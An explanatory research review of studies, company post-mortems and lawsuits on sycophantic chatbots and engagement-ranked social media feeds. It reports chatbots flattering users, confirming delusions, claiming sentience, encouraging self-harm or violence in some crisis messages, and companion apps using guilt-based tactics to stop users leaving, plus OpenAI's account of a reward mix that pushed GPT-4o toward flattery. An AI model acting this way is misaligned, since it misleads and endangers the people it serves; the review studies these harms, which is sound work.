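That balance depends on the flattering chatbot having something useful to add. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied a case where it added almost nothing. They asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but many people assume something narrower, such as "even numbers that go up by two". Participants told an AI system their guess, received another example that obeyed the rule, and could revise their guess before a final round.

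| Where the examples came from | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| A fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.1, with instructions to contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.1, with instructions to praise the participant | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.1, with instructions to confirm the guess | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.1, with no instructions on choosing examples | 5.9% |

People who used the ordinary chatbot were about a fifth as likely to find the rule as people who saw random examples. The ordinary chatbot also raised their confidence about as much as one told to confirm their guesses did.

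Batista and Griffiths show that this can happen even to someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a woman is 70% sure that the rule is "numbers that go up by two" and gives 30% to the true rule, "any even numbers", and that one in ten random sets of even numbers goes up by two. She tells the chatbot her guess, and it offers 8, 10, 12. If she takes this for a random example, she will calculate that it is ten times as likely under her guess as under the true rule. By Bayes' rule, her confidence rises to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1), or about 96%. A second such example takes it above 99%.

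But the chatbot chose 8, 10, 12 because of what she had said, so those numbers were no evidence for her guess. A random example would have had a 90% chance of ruling out her guess immediately.

The same reasoning implies that a chatbot can make individuals in a group of such people surer of themselves without bringing the group as a whole any closer to the truth. If 70% of them state the wrong guess and 30% the right one, and the chatbot picks examples to fit each guess, those who guessed wrong become more confident in the wrong rule, while most of those who guessed right reject it. The group's average confidence in the wrong rule is still exactly 70%.

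The fixed list is the closest thing in these experiments to an indifferent system, because its contents did not depend on what the participant thought. It did better than every version that responded to the participant, including one designed to prove them wrong. But the list was indifferent only to participants' opinions. The researchers had filled it with examples of the true rule, and a list unrelated to the rule would not have helped.

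The table also shows that praise was not the main problem, since the chatbot instructed to praise people had twice the success rate of the ordinary one. The choice of examples hurt participants, and a chatbot can choose examples badly even in a neutral tone.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison between the ordinary chatbot and the random list was exploratory, and more people in the random group dropped out before giving a final confidence rating. People's first guess at the puzzle also tends to be too narrow, which makes examples that fit the guess especially unhelpful. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, by contrast, the chatbot could supply facts and objections along with its flattery. A flattering system probably does the most damage when it is a person's only source of evidence and selects that evidence to suit what they already believe.

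### Which style people choose

Companies have more reason to supply flattery if people like it. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without telling them which was which. Asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

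Conlon and Schwardmann found a limit to this. Their participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this last difference was weak. Their study compared an ordinary, already flattering model with one that flattered even more, while the other study compared a sycophantic model with one whose validating language had been removed. People may like some flattery but dislike a lot of it. They may also want less of it when money depends on their decision than when they are talking about their personal lives.

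Letting users pick a style will do little to fix the problem if most of them pick the sycophantic one, and Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that developers will mainly have to change the models themselves. But demand may not push companies toward more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend toward greater sycophancy over time. The average model was about as sycophantic as their ordinary chatbot, and much less so than the one with extra instructions.

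### Old models and newer ones

Most of the models in these studies are now old. The participants who discussed their quarrels or spent three weeks asking for advice talked to GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The warmth experiment used GPT-4o and open models from the same year. Cheng and colleagues surveyed 11 models between March and August 2025, including GPT-5 and older systems such as Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

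There is less evidence on newer models, and it is mixed. The number puzzle used GPT-5.1, whose default behaviour was among the worst in the study. Conlon and Schwardmann randomly gave participants either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and concluded that the choice of model did not explain their results. That is some reason to think that findings from GPT-4o are not specific to that older model, at least for short conversations about a decision.

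None of these experiments tested a chatbot that knows its user well. In the three-week experiment, the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations, yet people felt better understood by it over the weeks. Many current products store what users have told them, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite early evidence that personalization can make a model more sycophantic.

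## What has approval-seeking by chatbots done to people outside the laboratory?

Most evidence from outside the laboratory comes from companies' accounts of their own mistakes, large samples of conversations, and lawsuits. It covers people researchers could not ethically put in a flattery experiment, such as those who are suicidal or losing touch with reality. None of these records has a control group, so they are better evidence of what chatbots told people than of how those people would have fared otherwise.

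### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update because the new version flattered users.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives more detail. OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, which cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had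 been holding sycophancy in check.

A made-up example shows how a modest change in the mixture can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 8 points and a flattering one 7, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 5 and 9. If the user ratings count for 10% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, 7.7 to 7.2. If they count for 30%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.6 to 7.1, and training pushes the model toward flattery.

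Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test prompts, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were mainly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no test for it in its launch process. It launched the update despite the testers' unease because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

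The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI had just added the thumbs ratings to the training, so a model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up by flattering people would also do well in the trial.

OpenAI said that its updated GPT-4o model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. A complaint on the company's user forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, describes the model calling people brilliant, visionary and even divine. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness for a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them.

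The rollout had started on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the update lasted roughly five days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, but neither explanation includes an estimate of how many of them the update harmed.

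OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials go well. The withdrawal removed the added flattery but left GPT-4o's usual tendency to agree.

### Distorted beliefs, judgments and actions

The update was an unusually obvious failure. *Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma and colleagues, looked for less obvious ones in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It counts people as disempowered to the extent that they hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or act against their own values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone really values, so the study mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower the person.

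| Type of potential | What the conversation could do | What a severe case looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Lead the user to form distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgment distortion | Replace the user's values with the AI's | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance |
| Action distortion | Hand the user's value-laden choices to the AI | The user outsources decisions in many areas of life |

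Severe cases were rare. The most common type, reality distortion, appeared at the severe level in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. But at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases. Personal topics carried more risk, with moderate or severe potential of some type in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

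Flattery caused only some of this. Claude most often distorted reality by validating what users already believed, as when it told people who suspected surveillance that their fears were "CONFIRMED". Action distortion more often involved writing complete messages for people to send to a partner or relative, which a chatbot can do without flattering anyone.

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. They found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Most of those who had adopted a false belief still held it. Some people had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and others regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

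Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound, because a person who regrets following advice may never return to the conversation to say so. But errors by the classifier, the AI model that sorted the conversations, could have inflated the figures. If it wrongly flagged just 1 in 5,000 harmless conversations, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.02%, more than the whole rate for actions. The figures are good evidence that such cases exist, but only a rough estimate of how many there are.

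The problem would be hard to correct with more user ratings. In a separate sample of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those where the user had actually adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only when there were signs that users had judged or acted against their own values, and those signs often included regret. A company that trained a chatbot on these ratings would discourage the harms users notice, but it would also reward the chatbot for some harms they miss.

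The preference model the researchers tested did not have this bias, but it didn't correct it either. They had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, and the preference model then picked the best. Choosing from more replies did not much change the share of disempowering answers, even though developers had trained the preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

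### Asking Claude what to do

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. These came from a sample of about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each with a different user. Another Claude model graded the 38,000 and judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of them. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality.

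Relationships made up 12% of the requests for guidance but about a third of the sycophantic conversations. Claude often agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, or helped people see romantic interest in ordinary friendliness. It was also twice as likely to be sycophantic when the user pushed back (18% compared with 9%), and users pushed back most often about relationships. If the woman who was about to cut off her sister had argued with a balanced answer, she would have been more likely to get the answer she wanted.

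The study covers what Claude wrote but not what people did next. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't measure whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead of Claude.

### Chat logs from delusional users

A random sample contains few of the people who were harmed most, so Moore, Anthis and colleagues sought them out for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). They collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from chatbot use. Some answered a survey, and others came through a support organisation, the Human Line Project. About four in five of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

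Around half of the logs involved pseudoscientific discoveries such as faster-than-light travel, and around half involved discussions of whether the AI was sentient. Some users performed rituals to preserve "their" chatbot from one session to the next. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

The researchers had a language model label each message, and its labels matched those of human judges 78% of the time on a sample. The paper gives the share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. Both figures are hard to interpret because they include messages that only summarised what the user had said, which a good counsellor also does. A more worrying finding is that 37.5% of the chatbot's messages attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. One told a user that their idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

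Conversations went on more than twice as long, on average, after either side expressed romantic interest. They also lasted at least 50% longer after the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient. Such replies may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed in the conversation may both talk for longer and draw out more of these replies. The logs aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

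The chatbots responded inconsistently to people in crisis. After 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm, they acknowledged the person's feelings 66% of the time and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56% of the time. In about 10% of cases they encouraged or facilitated self-harm. They did worse with 82 messages about violence toward others, which they discouraged only 17% of the time. The paper gives two figures, 17% and 33%, for how often they encouraged violence.

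Because Moore and colleagues selected people who had come to harm, their study can't show how common such cases are or whether these people would have stayed well without a chatbot. Psychiatrists were already describing patients with delusions about an "influencing machine" in 1919. But that machine existed only in the patient's mind and, unlike a chatbot, could not answer or tell the patient that the delusion was correct.

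### Whether newer models flatter less

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses the same logs to test newer models on real conversations. It took 589 passages from 18 users, gave each model the conversation up to one of the user's messages, and asked it to write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5.1, judged the replies.

| Behaviour | Original replies | GPT-4o, tested again | GPT-5.4 |
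|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Delusional content | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Romantic or personal attachment | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

GPT-4o did much better on the second attempt, even though it had written most of the original replies. The researchers had chosen passages in which the chatbot behaved badly, and a model that gives an unusually bad reply will often give a better one if it tries again. The fair comparison is therefore between GPT-4o's second attempt and GPT-5.4, which was sycophantic about 40% less often. The drop in delusional content was larger.

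Progress was uneven. GPT-5.4 was about as sycophantic as GPT-4 Turbo, which came before GPT-4o, so OpenAI had partly undone an earlier deterioration. But GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm or violence in 63% of the relevant replies, compared with 13% for GPT-4 Turbo. A version of Grok 4.20 still produced delusional content about 70% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 expressed attachment twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

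Longer conversations made some of these problems worse. Adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate of failures to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. A company that tests only short exchanges could miss this. However, the test makes each model continue a conversation that another chatbot has already steered in a bad direction. A model that questioned the user's ideas at the start might never have reached that point.

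Anthropic reports a similar improvement after training Claude Opus 4.7 on invented relationship problems that imitated the ways users push back. When given real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other topics. Anthropic can't say how much of this came from the new training, since many other things changed between the two models.

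These results suggest that developers can reduce flattery when they look for it, but that a newer or larger model won't necessarily produce less of it. Neither test covers the models released since then.

### Lawsuits over deaths

Families have sued chatbot companies over several deaths. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, had used Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. His mother sued after he died by suicide, and the company has since announced an end to open-ended roleplay for users under 18.

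Most of the later cases concern ChatGPT. *Raine v. OpenAI*, one of the best known, is about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that a San Francisco judge had joined it with a dozen others so that one court could handle their shared issues. According to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful-death claims among the early cases, for people aged 16 to 48.

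The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that the group had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December 2026. One of the newest is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. His family alleges that the chatbot acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised death, and did not end the conversation or alert anyone when he became suicidal.

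The central legal question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter rules on defective products. The families argue that OpenAI put emotional intimacy ahead of safety when it designed ChatGPT, and that this choice is a defect. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the families as still learning whether they can hold the company legally responsible.

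In a separate case, a federal judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, compare their claims to those Meta had recently settled over teenagers and social media.

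A legal complaint gives only the plaintiff's account and quotes only the messages the plaintiff chose. It can still make public conversations that nobody outside the company would otherwise see. If a case reaches trial, both sides can argue over the full transcript and what else was happening in the person's life.

### What people would have had instead

The number of lawsuits can't show whether chatbots have increased suicide overall. About 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 45,000 of 500 million ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. A 1% rise or fall in the rate would mean 450 more or fewer deaths a year, and a few dozen court cases couldn't reveal either change. Lawsuits also leave out people whose lives a chatbot helped to save.

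A company can be responsible for a person's death when its chatbot encouraged that person to die, even if the chatbot helps more people than it harms.

Some people who rely on chatbots have little other support. In the December 2025 sample, about a quarter of the conversations showing moderate or severe dependence involved someone whose other support had collapsed. Anthropic found that some people told Claude they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Only 22% of those seeking guidance mentioned another source of support, though others may have had one without mentioning it.

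There is also controlled evidence that a chatbot can help. In a randomised trial cited by Moore and colleagues, American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders either used a generative AI chatbot or stayed on a waiting list, and symptoms fell significantly among those who used it. But its developers built it for therapy, so the result may not carry over to a general assistant trained partly on approval.

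Whether people would have been better off with a search engine or a plain refusal depends on what they needed. A mother who can't afford a doctor might ask how much medicine to give her baby. A refusal wouldn't answer her question, and with a search engine she would have to work out which page applies to a child of that weight. A somewhat flattering chatbot could easily be better than both, because she isn't hoping for a particular answer that it might endorse, though it would still be dangerous if it got the dose wrong.

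A man who believes that his neighbours are spying on him might find a forum full of people with similar beliefs through a search engine, but the search engine wouldn't examine his evidence and tell him that he was right. A chatbot that refused to discuss the subject would give him no new support for his belief. Either would probably be better for him than a chatbot that confirms his suspicions for fifty messages, though neither would encourage him to doubt them or see a doctor, as a less flattering chatbot could.

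The best response to someone who is suicidal is the hardest to determine. A search engine can display a crisis line number, and so can a chatbot that refuses to talk. Moore and colleagues doubt that this is enough for everyone, since many of their participants went through repeated crises while using chatbots. They also note that talking about suicidal thoughts can help. In their logs, the chatbots acknowledged the person's feelings almost seven times as often as they encouraged self-harm. If those were the only two effects, refusing to talk would have been safer only if an encouraging reply did more than about seven times as much harm as an acknowledging reply did good, which is quite possible when the harm may be a death. The ratio is probably more favourable among ordinary users, because these logs came from people who had already been harmed.

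## Does a feed that learns what holds your attention harm you more than one that ignores you?

Social media allows a more direct test than chatbots do, because a platform can give the same person either kind of feed. A ranked feed predicts which posts a user will react to and shows those first. A chronological feed shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows, regardless of their effect. This makes it an indifferent system, except that users choose the accounts. Several teams have switched users from one feed to the other and measured what changed.

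Facebook's 2018 redesign is the clearest case of misdirected care in a ranked feed, because the company's chief executive said publicly that the redesign was for users' well-being.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would encourage people to interact more with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with other people, and predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) used internal documents to describe what happened next.

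The company also had a business motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared users might eventually leave. According to KEYT, a local news site, Facebook came up with the new metric quickly that December. An employee in a training video saw no conflict between the two motives: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

Facebook's meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric gave a post one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment. Facebook then adjusted the score according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

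The formula measured how much people responded to a post but not whether the exchange did them any good. If a friend's wedding photo got 200 likes and two comments, it would score 260 points before any adjustment. An article that started a fight and got ten likes and 20 long, furious comments would score 610. The angry-face emoji counted as much as the heart. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that Facebook valued each reaction at five likes because reacting took an extra step and suggested a stronger emotional response.

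After Facebook changed its feed, one BuzzFeed post about things white people say drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform." BuzzFeed was losing traffic and had its own reasons to complain, but Facebook's researchers reached similar conclusions. A Polish political party told them that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, in which people change their behavior to score well on a measure at the expense of its purpose.

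The change did some good. Time spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, and users found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. The decline in comments slowed. But when Facebook surveyed users that summer, many felt that their feeds had got worse.

Facebook's data scientists traced part of the problem to a component that promoted a post if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on or share it. In spring 2020, the company reduced this component for civic and health information after early tests showed that doing so limited the spread of false content. When staff proposed a wider reduction, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but, according to a colleague's memo, wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI, a metric Facebook had introduced to stand for healthier interactions, had become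 a reason to leave a known problem in place. In August 2021, the company announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

These documents compare the 2018 feed with Facebook's earlier ranked feed, so they don't show that a chronological feed would have been better. A Facebook spokesman also pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed.

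### The 2020 election experiment

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) compared the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. Working with Meta, which owns both platforms, they randomly gave some consenting American users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election, while the others kept the ranked feed.

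Participants with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than those with the ranked feed. University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that the chronological group spent 37% more time there than the average American user, and the ranked group 73% more (1.37/1.73 ≈ 0.79). Some of the difference went to other ranked feeds. According to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, participants with the chronological feed spent about two more hours on TikTok over the study and nearly six more on YouTube.

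On Facebook, the chronological feed cut uncivil posts by 43%, from about 3.2% of the feed to 1.8%, but increased content from untrustworthy sources by 69%, from about 2.6% to 4.4%. A chronological feed orders posts only by time, so it can't push an unreliable source down the page as a ranked feed can.

The ranked feed may have shown less untrustworthy content than usual. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to it during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud. They estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after the election. If the changes lowered the ranked group's share by 24% throughout the study and didn't affect the chronological feed, the usual ranked share would have been about 3.4%. The chronological feed would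 still have contained more untrustworthy content, but only about 28% more. This correction is rough because the drop began partway through the study and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

The episode also shows that a company can choose to make a ranked feed more truthful. Some Facebook employees have said that Meta later withdrew the emergency measures for the sake of growth.

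Participants with the chronological feed did not become detectably less polarized on issues or less hostile to the other party, and they knew about as much about politics as the other participants. A companion experiment removed reshared posts, which Facebook's own researchers had blamed for spreading anger and falsehoods. Participants saw 31% less untrustworthy content, but they also saw less than half as much political news and knew less about the news. Polarization again stayed about the same.

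Three months may have been too short, and participants' friends were still using ranked feeds, which could affect what those friends passed on. Michael Wagner, an academic the project appointed as its observer, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied Twitter's feed without the company's help. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

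| What users reported | Ranked tweets compared with chronological ones (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

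The ranked tweets made people angrier but also slightly happier, and users liked them slightly more overall. But for political content, Twitter's ranking chose tweets that users wanted less than the ones they would have seen in order of posting. Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the ranked feed, so time spent was a poor guide to what they valued in political content.

One remedy is to rank tweets by what people say they want. The researchers simulated this by picking each user's ten favourites from the roughly 20 tweets. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Users' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly from their opinions after seeing Twitter's choices. Asking people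 what they want is a better proxy for what they value than tracking their clicks, but it may also give them a feed that favours their own political side.

The simulation could draw on only 20 tweets, and Twitter had chosen about half of them for engagement. The study also measured people's reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may fade within the hour.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

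Turning off a ranked feed is a fair test of its effects only if those effects go away once it is off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both turning the feed on and turning it off. In the summer of 2023, they recruited American users, about a quarter of whom had been using the chronological feed. They randomly assigned everyone to one feed or the other for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study.

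| Outcome | Ranking switched on (percentage points) | Ranking switched off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Each figure compares people who switched with similar people who didn't. All the changes from switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, but none of the changes from switching it off were.

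The likely reason is that the ranked feed changed whom people followed. It showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed and 27% more from political activists. People who switched to it were more likely to start following conservative activists. By the end, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turn the ranking off still follow the accounts they found through it. This may explain why the 2020 experiment, which only turned the ranking off, found no political effect.

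The study doesn't quite prove that the effects persist, because nobody in it had the algorithm switched on and then off again. The researchers infer persistence from two groups, and those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the pattern, but the groups could have differed in ways the survey missed, such as how much they like to be in control.

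It is also debatable whether the change was a harm, since some people would call becoming more conservative an improvement. One could still object that the feed changed people's opinions without their asking for it, and that switching a setting didn't restore the old ones. The study can't separate the effect of ranking for engagement from that of the owner's preferences.

On other measures, the ranked feed did no detectable harm. Switching it on or off did not significantly change partisanship, hostility between the parties or people's reported well-being.

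### What everyone else sees and does

These experiments changed some users' feeds but not the supply of posts. If ranking leads political parties to write nastier posts, as Facebook's researchers heard in Poland, those posts also appear in chronological feeds, so comparing the two kinds of feed misses the harm. Milli and colleagues note that the long-term effects of ranking could therefore be larger than those they measured. Switching everybody on a platform to a chronological feed might have a bigger effect than any of these studies found.

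Other users can also make a platform harder to leave. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The answers could affect real payments, so students had a reason to be honest.

On average, TikTok users wanted $55 to leave the app on their own, and Instagram users wanted $47. By the usual economic measure, the apps were benefiting them. But the average TikTok user would have paid $24, and the average Instagram user $6, to have the app switched off for all participants at their university, including themselves.

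If a campus without TikTok counts as zero, then by these averages using the app along with everyone else is worth about −$24, and being the only one to leave is worth $55 less, or about −$79. A student with these valuations opens the app every day because leaving alone would be worse, but she would be better off if it didn't exist. A company that measured her visits would conclude that it was serving her well. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who wanted the app gone why they stayed, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

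More than half of Instagram users, however, placed no negative value on having it on campus, and only a third of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok. That third is hard to reconcile with the 60% who put a negative value on keeping it for the four weeks, though people may want a month's break from something they would not abolish. The participants were all students, who may feel more pressure to keep up with one another than older people do.

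These results compare having a platform with having none at all, so they do not show that ranking causes the harm. A student who stayed off a chronological Instagram would still wonder what she had missed. Only 5% of students wanted a world without a maps app, which people find useful whether or not their friends have it.

### Chatbots that don't want you to go

The feeds in these experiments mostly select posts written by other people. A companion chatbot, offered as a friend or partner, writes its own messages and can respond when the user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps and reported that the apps answered 37% of them with a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something the user would miss.

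The team also ran experiments in which some people received such a reply and others an ordinary goodbye. The manipulative replies increased engagement after people said goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed because they were curious or annoyed, not because they were enjoying themselves. The tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app, so a company that tracked only conversation length could be driving away its customers.

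A companion app that simply said goodbye would have served these users better, at least in that moment. The experiments don't show whether people would be better off without one, since a lonely person might get a lot out of the rest of the conversation.

General-purpose chatbots may face a milder version of the same pressure. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for chatbots optimized for well-being, and point out that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward longer use even when a person would benefit from less. Training on immediate reactions adds to the pressure, because a developer may never find out that a user followed a chatbot's advice and regretted it a month later.

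They propose that companies offer an optional mode judged by later outcomes, such as less regret or progress toward the user's own goals. Users would choose whether the chatbot should carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them, and could overrule it. Nobody has shown that such a mode works. It would also reach only the people who turned it on, and more than half of participants in the style experiment described earlier preferred the sycophantic chatbot. Reported regret would be a proxy too, and a chatbot could lower it by persuading people that their decisions were good.

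### The 2026 trials over harm to minors

The feed experiments mostly recruited adults, so their null results are weak evidence about children. Much of the recent public evidence about children has come from American courts. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported verdicts in New Mexico and Los Angeles on consecutive days in March.

In the Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The judge refused to order a new trial, and Meta and YouTube appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social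 media addiction* (2026).

Section 230, a US law, shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay, which automatically starts the next video. ABC News reported that the jury decided YouTube had designed its platform to hook young users "without concern for their well-being". That is closer to indifference than to misdirected care, but it differs from the indifference of a chronological feed because a company that wants a child's attention has a reason to learn what will hold it.

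In August, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million, most of it for treatment services for young people, according to the Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). Later that month, Meta settled with 47 states, eight days into a trial brought by state attorneys general. Meta also agreed to stronger child-safety measures, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) and a later report by Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states*. The later report puts the settlement at up to $18 billion.

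The Los Angeles jury had to judge whether a product harmed one woman. It did not have to estimate the product's effect on children in general, or decide whether she would have done better with a chronological feed. We learn less from settlements, because they end a case before anybody rules on the cause. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that in October, during another trial, Meta settled with a teenager who said that its apps were addictive by design and had damaged her mental health.

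## What happens when a system overrides people for their own good?

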